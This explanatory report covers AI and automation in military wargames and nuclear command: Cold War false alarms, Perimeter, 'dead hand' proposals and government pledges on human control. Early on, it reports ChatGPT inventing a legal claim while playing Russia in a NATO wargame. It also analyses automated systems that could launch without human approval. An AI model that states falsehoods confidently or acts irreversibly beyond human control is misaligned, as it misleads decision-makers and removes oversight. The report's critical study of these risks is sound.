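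The players caught at least one mistake. ChatGPT declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. A gamemaster had been checking ChatGPT's moves for obvious errors but let this one through. ChatGPT also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, although Russia doesn't sell Poland any.

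When ChatGPT, playing Russia, made a false legal claim, the players had few ways to tell whether it was a deliberate tactic or a software error, because ChatGPT gave little explanation of why it chose one move over another. Russia might invent such a claim on purpose, and the players had a useful argument about how to respond. But if players mistake a software error for a Russian tactic, they may learn something false about Russia.

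The attachés wrote their own options, and the AI only created the problem they had to solve. Their willingness to challenge it is encouraging, but people expect an enemy to lie and may be much less suspicious of software from their own headquarters. Wolfe did not set out to evaluate the players' decisions, so the game does not show how often they missed errors.

### Machines on the players' own side

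RAND, an American research organisation, examined that situation in a 2020 study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which had people play out a confrontation in East Asia where both sides relied on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers concluded that machines may be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. The machines were imaginary, so the result shows what informed people expected machines to do, which fits the flash war argument but can't confirm it.

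A 2021 study mentioned by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. This is a correlation, and the more automated games may also have differed in their scenarios or players.

The US Air Force's human-machine planning trials in 2025 came closest to real decision support. Software and human planners both produced courses of action for simulated air operations. After one round, an Air Force general said the software had produced ten options within seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. The general added that not all of the software's options were workable. The Air Force later announced much better results, with nearly all of the best software's plans rated viable, compared with about half of the human ones.

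These trials measured how quickly plans were produced and how good they were, but not how often an officer picked an unworkable plan because the software had suggested it. The headline figures also leave out the time needed to check the plans. A planner who spends two minutes on each of ten options needs 20 minutes, which is longer than the human team took to write three of its own. More options could still be worth the extra time if one is much better than anything people would have thought of.

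### Automation bias in wargames

None of these studies measured automation bias. The games between models involved no people. In the NATO game, nobody counted the errors the players missed, and the Air Force's published results cover the plans, not the people choosing between them. The experiments on aircraft identification and strike approval tested individuals making separate decisions, whereas a planning staff argues, divides up the work and defers to rank. A group might catch more errors than one person would, or everyone might assume that somebody else had checked.

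*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), a small laboratory study, examines how people assign blame for errors when they see the results late. This matters in planning because a bad plan may take days to fail. In the study, 26 video-game players committed aircraft against an adversary after reading suggestions from AI agents in a chat box. A sample this small, made up only of gamers, is weak evidence of how a military staff would behave.

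Researchers could measure automation bias in a wargame by giving every team the same crisis and intelligence, and giving half of them software that recommends a plausible plan with a serious flaw. They would then compare how often the two groups adopted that plan. They could also have the software leave out an obviously good option and see whether teams with the software were less likely to think of it.

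The main obstacle is finding enough participants, because a team that makes one joint decision counts as a single observation. If 20 per cent of teams would choose the flawed plan without the software and 40 per cent with it, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With five officers to a team, the two groups would require about 800 officers.

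## How did automation and human judgment work in Cold War nuclear warning?

On several occasions during the Cold War, American or Soviet computers showed a nuclear attack that wasn't happening, and the people on duty had minutes to decide whether the warning was real. These false alarms came closer than any wargame can to the moment when officers believe that real missiles are on their way.

### From the sensor to the launch crew

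An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. From the early 1970s, American infrared satellites could detect the heat of its engines, which gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning. Radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain picked it up about 15 minutes before impact. A missile fired from a submarine off the coast might leave only three to seven minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. William Odom, a White House military aide, once took a call about such a missile off Oregon, which turned out to be a false alarm. He said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

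The US Air Force automated detection, tracking and message handling from the beginning. According to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's official history of the northern radars, computers were to calculate each missile's path and forecast its point of impact to within 300 miles. At the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, more computers combined the data and sent warning messages to three other command centres. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and two served the Pentagon. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in NORAD's part of the system alone.

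People decided what a warning meant by conferring over the phone. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction by Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, describes three levels of conference call. Duty officers held the lowest, a missile display conference, 1,500 to 2,000 times a year in 1979 and 1980. More senior commanders joined at the next level, a threat assessment conference. Only a missile attack conference would bring in the president, and by 1980 nobody had called one.

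If the president ordered a launch, the Pentagon would send the crews a short encrypted message. They would check it against sealed codes, and no one person could carry it out alone, as Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, explains. For a missile coming from Russia, the steps looked roughly like this:

| Step | Who or what did it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | Infrared satellites | 25–30 minutes before impact |
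| Track the missile | Radars and computers | About 15 minutes before impact |
| Judge whether the attack is real | Officers in conference | A few minutes |
| Decide how to respond | The president | Perhaps 3 to 10 minutes |
| Check the order and launch | Crews acting in pairs | A few minutes |

Without waiting for a conference, SAC's duty controller could also send bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Unlike a missile launch, which is irreversible, this step was easy to reverse.

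### The Moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, NORAD received signals from the new radar at Thule, Greenland, that indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar's beam had bounced off the rising Moon. The Moon is more than 80 times as far away as the radar's intended range, but a radar calculates distance from an echo's delay, so a very late echo of one pulse can look like a prompt echo of a later one.

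The site had entered initial service only four days earlier. To save money, the Air Force had opened it without the tracking radar that planners had counted on to reduce false alarms, and construction of that radar began the same month. Accounts differ on whether NORAD's staff calmly checked the system or came close to panic, but the staff recognised the alarm as false, and scientists found a reliable fix within weeks. The designers had not anticipated the Moon as a cause of error, and the 99.9 per cent figure could cover only the causes they had anticipated.

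### The simulated attack of 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD and both Pentagon command centres showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Test software had somehow sent a simulated attack to the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

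Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president on board. Missile crews strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared mentally to launch, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

NORAD's staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and after six minutes the satellites hadn't confirmed the warning either. The check worked because people could reach the sensors by a route that bypassed the faulty display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for some people to doubt the warning from the start.

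A similar mistake occurred in March 1980. During a test of an unfinished radar site, a simulated target registered as real and NORAD convened a conference, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events*. NORAD eventually moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

### A 46-cent chip

NORAD's computers constantly tested the lines to the other centres by sending a message that gave the number of attacking missiles, normally 000. In mid-1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

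At about 02:25 Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines. By 02:28 NORAD had reported that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft.

False readings then reappeared. SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 02:37 a Pentagon display showed 200 from submarines. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference at 02:39 and raised it to a threat assessment conference ten minutes later, although a Senate report says every command post was by then convinced the data were wrong. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended at 02:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading. In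 a real attack, the missiles from submarines would have landed long before then.

Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for the second conference. The officers had direct data from satellites and some radars showing no attack, but still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. He suggests that adding the option "I don't trust this thing" to their checklist might have helped.

Three days later NORAD returned its computers to the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and the false numbers came back. SAC again sent its crews to their bombers. The Pentagon's conference ended after four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. NORAD then replaced the dummy warnings with ordinary test messages and added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data it was based on.

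Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. They probably belong to the June alarm, which fits the hour much better.

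### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported five American missile launches at its highest confidence level. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Five missiles seemed far too few for the start of a nuclear war, and he had doubts about the satellite technology. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, ground radar, which was more reliable and would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

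Petrov was brave and correct to judge the 1983 alarm false, but he was one check among several. The computer sent such alarms up the chain automatically, and at least three levels of command above the satellite centre would have assessed this one. Soviet plans at the time also called for waiting until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory before launching. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) states that in the tense climate of 1983 a retaliatory strike "would have been almost certain" if Petrov had reported an attack. That is doubtful, though nobody knows what his superiors would have done.

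### What does a second sensor add?

After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, the US Department of Defense issued guidance that favoured "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as infrared satellites and radar. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. Hays describes it as a requirement meant to stop false alarms from driving nuclear decisions.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor raises one false alarm a year and detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a million days there would be, on average, one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 2,740 false alarms. Any given alarm would therefore have only about a 0.04 per cent chance of being real.

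If a second, independent sensor had the same rates, both would raise a false alarm on the same day about 7.5 times in a million days. If both reported an attack, the chance that it was real would rise to about 12 per cent.

In a crisis with a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of attack, a single alarm has about a 27 per cent chance of being real. The same warning from the same sensor is far more credible than it was before the crisis, and a false alarm is far more dangerous.

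| What the sensors report | Chance it is real on a quiet day | Chance it is real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.04% | 27% |
| Two alarms, fully independent | 12% | 99% |
| Two alarms, if one false alarm in ten affects both sensors | 0.35% | 78% |

The second row is a conservative estimate because any two alarms on the same day count as a coincidence. If the alarms had to occur within half an hour of each other, coincidences would be rarer and the 12 per cent would rise to about 76 per cent. The last row would barely change, because a shared fault tends to set off both alarms at once.

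Data from different sensors can share a fault. In 1979 and 1980 the errors arose in NORAD's computers, which handled data from every sensor, so a second sensor would not have helped an officer who saw its data only through those computers. Two satellites of the same type can also produce the same error. Forden (2008) explains that Russia has therefore watched the American missile fields from two very different orbits, because a cloud that reflects sunlight towards one satellite is unlikely to do so towards the other.

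Two sensors can also correctly detect a missile and still mislead people about whether it is part of an attack. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. According to GAO, NORAD called a threat assessment conference. The launch was real, so any number of sensors could have confirmed it.

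If satellites give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack and radars about 15, a commander who waits for radar to confirm the satellite warning loses 10 to 15 minutes. A missile from a nearby submarine may arrive too soon for the commander to wait at all.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a response. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter so that its surviving missiles could still receive launch orders if that happened.

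The National Security Archive describes the Soviet Perimeter system as "semi-automatic". Under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in a deep underground bunker could launch special rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

These triggers were much harder to set off by mistake than a satellite alarm, which could be set off by sunlight that looked like a missile launch. Hardly anything looks like several nuclear explosions followed by silence from the capital. The bunker crew controlled the final step, but they probably had less room for judgment than Petrov because, underground and out of contact, they would have known little beyond what the system reported. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was troubled that so few people, relying on so much automation, could send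 the launch orders.

It is unclear whether Perimeter was ever fully automatic. The Archive includes the crew in its description of the system, but notes that only Russian declassification can show how the system developed.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Nuclear attacks are as rare as they were in 1980, and the time to judge a warning is as short. The officers in 1980 acted on what a screen showed even though their other sensors contradicted it, so people can feel pressure to trust even a simple machine. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown a sophisticated AI algorithm's assessment instead of random numbers. A call to NORAD could have settled the matter in 1980 because its staff knew what the sensors had detected, but a call might not help if the staff didn't know how the algorithm had reached its assessment.

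The rarity of attacks creates another problem for machine learning. Engineers have no real nuclear attack to learn from, so they would have to train a warning program largely on simulated ones. The screens in 1979 showed a simulated attack, so such a program might well have classified it as real.

Nazir and Imtiaz argue that Petrov could override his console because he understood how the satellites worked and knew they could fail. An official who sees a neural network's estimate of a 94 per cent chance of a launch, with no way to reconstruct how it was produced, is in a worse position. But the older systems weren't transparent either. Nobody could reproduce the 1979 failure, and the defense secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that the chip suspected in the 1980 failure did not fail again when tested.

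Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave people more time for discussion. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it, because people would have to check the AI's warning, which could use up the time saved. How long this took would depend on the kind of check. Checking whether any sensor had detected a missile took about three minutes in June 1980, but working out why a neural network produced a missile warning could take far longer than the missile's flight.

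False data spread quickly in 1979, when the simulated attack appeared at several command centres at once. Today many more systems could pass on an error, and many more people could use the result. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that mistakes could spread across linked systems, and that leaders may not realise AI has shaped the intelligence they see. Officers in 1980 at least knew which display to doubt, but if a hundred analysts used the same language model, their reports might all repeat one mistake while seeming to confirm it independently.

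### Did people prevent disaster?

People contributed to these false alarms as well as catching them. Engineers designed a line test that looked like a real warning, and somebody ran test software on live computers. SAC sounded its alert on 6 June 1980 even though the same fault had caused a false alarm three days earlier. One remedy was more automation. Software that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its incoming data could have stopped the June alarms before any officer saw them.

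Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent a false warning from leading to anything irretrievable. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less confident. He argued that the design of the command system was at fault, though officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape. He also argued that if tension had been higher, or the Soviets had tested a missile at the same moment, officials might have launched bombers, or worse. GAO testified in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

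The peaceful outcomes are weaker evidence than they look. If, for illustration, the alarms of 1960, 1979, June 1980 and 1983 had each carried a one-in-five chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 41 per cent chance that all four ended peacefully. The historical record may also be skewed towards peaceful outcomes, because a nuclear war might have left no historians to record the alarm that caused it.

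The surviving records are also incomplete. Before June 1980 NORAD didn't log false messages from its own computers and communications equipment, though it said these occurred two or three times a year. The Soviet Union apparently had a training-tape accident of its own in the 1970s, but little is public about it.

Famous alarms also make the system look worse than it was in ordinary use. Real physical signals triggered more than 3,000 missile display conferences in 1979 and 1980, but GAO lists only five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980. Officers therefore dismissed nearly all of these signals at the lowest level. However, fewer than 100 signals a year looked like possible threats to North America, so most of the officers' practice at dismissing signals came from easy cases.

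## Should any part of a nuclear launch decision be automated?

In every Cold War false alarm, a launch would still have needed people to carry it out. A few American strategists now want a system that could retaliate without them, because they fear an attack that leaves nobody alive to give the order, or no time to give it. Hardly any other experts agree. Using AI in the steps before a launch, such as reading sensor data and drafting options, has much more support, but what governments have promised about those steps is less clear.

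### The case for automatic retaliation

A state that threatens to use nuclear weapons has to convince its enemy that it would use them, even though the enemy might then destroy it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can make such a threat believable by giving up some control over what happens. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can make an accident more likely by moving closer to the edge, and the other may then give in. Similarly, when two drivers race towards each other, the one who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve.

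A machine that launches by itself is the extreme form of this idea, because it would fire whether or not retaliation still served any purpose. States have used milder versions in which a person still has to decide to fire. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch in various circumstances, and a state can also keep its missiles on high alert.

Automatic retaliation would also guard against decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces before they can respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this purpose but apparently left the final step to a crew. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, an essay first published in 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States may need a system that goes further and works out the response itself.

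Lowther and McGiffin wrote that they were concerned mainly about the shrinking time to respond to an attack, not about which solution the United States chose. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the country, and land-based missiles about half an hour, but a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives to AI. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles so close to its enemies that they would be equally short of time and might agree to arms control. They saw drawbacks in all of these, and in AI too. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) explained that they had chosen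 a provocative title to attract readers, and that most of the interest was critical.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes how the system would work. After the election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the response closest to the one chosen in advance. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. The president would switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy. At each step that used AI, several algorithms of different design would have to agree before the data went any further, and a person would step in if they didn't.

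Lowther and McGiffin mention an American precedent, a switch on early B-52 bombers that would detonate their nuclear bombs if enemy defences incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. But somebody had already sent the bomber to attack, whereas a dead hand would also have to determine whether a war had begun.

### Are automated threats more convincing?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested Schelling's logic on the British public and on members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In the scenario, Putin then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO ignored the warning. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to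 launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Each member of the public read one version, and MPs read both in random order.

The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the nuclear threat that left the decision to Putin.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
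| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | significantly higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Support for crossing the line | lower | lower, not significant | about 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | over 13 points higher | significantly higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it wasn't. That survey was an easy test because participants read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later surveys.

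Automation made the MPs less willing to cross the line, even though they didn't think it made nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. The effect is small. Nine percentage points among 117 MPs is 10 or 11 people, and the difference on the full seven-point scale was 0.18 of a point.

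Mentioning nuclear weapons at all had clearer effects. In the first survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use them rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

An automated threat would probably be less convincing in real life than in these surveys. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the machine was on. A real enemy might have no way to check, and a state could claim to have switched on a machine it never built. Participants may also have taken switching it on as a sign of Putin's determination, whatever they thought of computers.

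The surveys are also only indirect evidence about the American proposal. In the scenario, Putin is trying to keep conquered territory, while Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Most people would find it easier to believe that a country would retaliate after such an attack, so automation would add less credibility to the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that some state will be tempted to build these systems, but they don't recommend it.

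### What if the machine is wrong?

Any gain in deterrence has to outweigh the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a surprise attack on the United States is one in 10,000 a year and that a dead hand would halve it. It would then prevent one attack every 20,000 years on average, so it would do more harm than good if it launched by mistake more often than that. Testing could not establish an error rate that low.

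Using automatic mode only in a crisis makes the standard easier to meet. If the chance of an attack were one in 1,000 a day and the machine halved it, one mistaken launch in 2,000 days of use, or about five and a half years, would cancel out the benefit. That is still a demanding standard, given that American warning computers displayed false attacks on three days in the seven months from November 1979. There is also more unusual activity in a crisis that could be mistaken for an attack.

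Lowther and McGiffin rely on the agreement of several algorithms to catch such errors. If three algorithms each misread one confusing signal in 100, independently of one another, all three would misread about one in a million. If a tenth of their mistakes had a common cause, such as the same simulated training data, all three would misread about one in 1,000. A person has to step in when the algorithms disagree, but that person may have been killed in a decapitation attack.

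Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst, adds in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that an enemy will interfere with the data. He objects to a comparison with the board game Go, which computers play better than any human, because a Go program always has accurate data on where the pieces are. Before a nuclear war, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack satellites and communications links. A system that treated lost data as a sign of attack could start a war by mistake. If engineers made it ignore such losses, it might miss the attack it was built to answer.

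Hackers could try to trigger an automated launch system or disable it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which some teams of officers, officials and academics had a cyber weapon that could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams that had it launched a nuclear attack. Keeping the system off the internet wouldn't be enough to protect it, since Stuxnet, an American and Israeli computer attack, damaged an Iranian nuclear plant that was offline.

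A machine that nobody can stop makes the most convincing threat, but nobody could stop it from starting a war by mistake either. Lowther and McGiffin's version lets the president switch back to manual mode. This is safer, but the enemy may again doubt that the president would let the machine fire. A response planned in peacetime can allow only for the cases that somebody foresaw, and a president might have good reasons not to retaliate as planned, for example if a rogue officer had fired a single missile or the enemy had already offered to stop.

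O'Brien also thinks the time pressure is exaggerated. Over long distances, Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary missile, so leaders get more warning, although it's harder to tell where it will land. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast have been a threat for decades. Most importantly, the United States always has nuclear-armed submarines at sea that would survive a surprise attack on its territory. A president who can rely on them doesn't have to fire within six minutes, or before the enemy's weapons land.

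Someone still has to give the submarines an order, and O'Brien suggests ways to make that more certain without AI, such as mobile command posts and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. Submarines could also carry a letter of last resort, as British ones do, with sealed instructions that the captain opens if an attack has destroyed the government. Unlike a machine with preset responses, the captain can think about the instructions.

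This reply is strong for the United States, Britain and France, but it may not always hold. Shanahan warns that AI able to reliably find submarines or mobile launchers could make a state doubt that it could retaliate. Horowitz expects such doubts to make automation more tempting. Even so, nearly all scholars who see benefits in nuclear AI want people to make the launch decision. Schwartz and Horowitz quote two of them, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who insist on a human in the loop for choosing targets and using the weapons.

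### The steps before a launch

Early warning is an obvious use for AI. Software could learn to distinguish a missile's heat from sunlight reflected off clouds, which caused the false alarm that Petrov had to catch. Satellites have recorded many real launches, so engineers would have more data for training it than for training software to recognise an attack. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whom Lowther and McGiffin quoted in 2019, also expected machine learning to improve detection and help analysts compare data from different sources. The danger is that the software could detect something new, as the Greenland radar did when it picked up the Moon, and misidentify it with great confidence.

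AI could also help with intelligence fusion, and O'Brien gives a Cold War example. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis. In the meantime American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that nuclear warheads were there. Software that matched the two sightings could have been extremely valuable.

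An enemy could plant forged video or messages for AI software to find. Shanahan, a retired general, thinks language models are a more immediate risk than most people assume. An analyst might use one for a report that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and the report's conclusions could enter nuclear planning with no label showing that AI was used. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

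Officers then have to assess the attack, which includes estimating its size, its targets and the enemy's aim. With faster software, a president could learn sooner whether one base or the whole country was in danger. The assessment may still be a guess, because a glide vehicle's target can remain unclear until the last few seconds. The data may also be biased. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials fed VRYAN, a program that estimated the risk of an American first strike, selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. This contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise. A modern model could be biased in the same way if the people who label its training data share one view of the enemy.

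When the president must choose a response, AI could quickly check which options are still possible. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so they would face the decision for the first time in a real attack. Their manual mode would remind the president of a decision made calmly in advance. But the president might rely too much on that reminder in an attack that only roughly resembled the scenario, and the list of options might leave out waiting or calling the enemy. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that algorithms will give commanders menus of options that omit more creative solutions. The experiment by Jensen and colleagues shows that a fixed list can exclude such options, since models proposed conditional cooperation once "None of the above" was available. Presidents could practice without AI by joining the exercises.

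Communications software could send orders around damaged links. Hays says NC3 must ensure that forces can always use nuclear weapons when the president orders it and never otherwise. A routing program that dropped or delayed messages could block or delay a launch the president had ordered, or an order to end the attack. If AI also checked whether orders were genuine, it could accept a false one and allow a launch the president had not ordered. The United States is replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems, which Hays expects to be faster and more resilient but open to new kinds of cyberattack.

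### What is already in use?

The public evidence on AI in nuclear systems is thin and partly contradictory. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, though he considered its use in neighbouring systems, such as computer vision from Project Maven, almost certain. But in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, had told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". According to Hays, Cotton also spoke of closing the gap towards adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture", which sounds like the intention Shanahan saw no evidence of.

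The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that by February 2026, participants in a Washington roundtable took it for granted that AI was already part of some NC3 components, though they didn't say which ones. They listed eight possible uses, including maintenance and nuclear weapons research, so the disagreement may partly be about what counts as NC3. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a program that predicts when a radio will break down is very different from one used to warn the president that an attack has begun.

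Less is known about Russia and China. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it, but he has not said that it uses AI. Kimball writes that the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces are racing to bring AI into nuclear command as well as conventional systems, but gives no Russian or Chinese example.

### Could AI give leaders more time?

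Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it could make nuclear war less likely by reducing false alarms and detecting real attacks sooner. If software cut the assessment of a warning from four minutes to one, a president with seven minutes to decide would have ten. Leaders would gain that time only if their procedures let them use it, and a military that values speed might plan to launch three minutes earlier instead. One panellist at the Washington roundtable argued that slowness can be useful because talks between people give both sides a chance to calm down.

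Fewer false alarms would be a clear benefit, but each remaining one could be more dangerous. The sensor in the Cold War example raised one false alarm a year, and when it reported an attack on a quiet day, it had only a 0.04 per cent chance of being right. If AI cut its false alarms by nine-tenths, officers would face one every ten years, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 0.4 per cent. An officer who had seen the new software work for nine years without a false alarm might believe the next alarm, even though it would still be more than 99 per cent likely to be false.

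This is still a good argument for using AI to filter out false signals, as long as officers can also check the raw sensor data. It is a much weaker argument for letting AI recommend a response, since a recommendation adds no information to what the sensors detected.

### What have governments promised?

Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements that governments have made about human control of nuclear weapons. The main ones differ in scope:

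| Who and when | What the statement covers |
|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI |
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
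| US and China, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions |
| China, November 2025 | Human control of "all relevant weapons systems", with people taking ultimate responsibility |
| India, February 2026 | Human control of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
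| US, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions |

Pakistan has also said it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea don't appear in the association's list.

The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the final decision. Suppose software reports an attack with 97 per cent confidence and gives a president three ways to strike back. If the president freely picked one, the decision would comply with the statement. The president could still have started a war over a false alarm, just as the prosecutor in Davidovic's comparison freely brings charges on incomplete evidence.

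The American, British and French wording goes further because it includes "informing" the decision. Read strictly, it would require a person to control every warning and assessment that mattered. But the governments haven't said what that person must do, so an analyst who forwards an AI summary without opening the data behind it could count as a human in the loop. Shanahan notes that the joint paper of August 2022 doesn't mention AI. He adds that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI included much the same promise, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

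The American statute is narrower than the Posture Review. In Section 1638 of the defence act, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry it out. Hays calls this a policy statement. The wording he quotes covers weapons and orders but not the evidence a president uses to decide.

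### Russia and the United Nations votes

Russia says people matter in nuclear decisions but avoids specific commitments. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it said that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by its top military and political leaders. The report doesn't include a commitment to have a person approve every launch or check every warning. It also leaves unclear what happens with Perimeter, which is meant for use if those leaders are dead.

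In a December 2024 document, Russia described human control over weapons with AI as an important constraint. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. The resolution demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including any AI in them. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that explain how they will ensure this and confirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear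 weapons".

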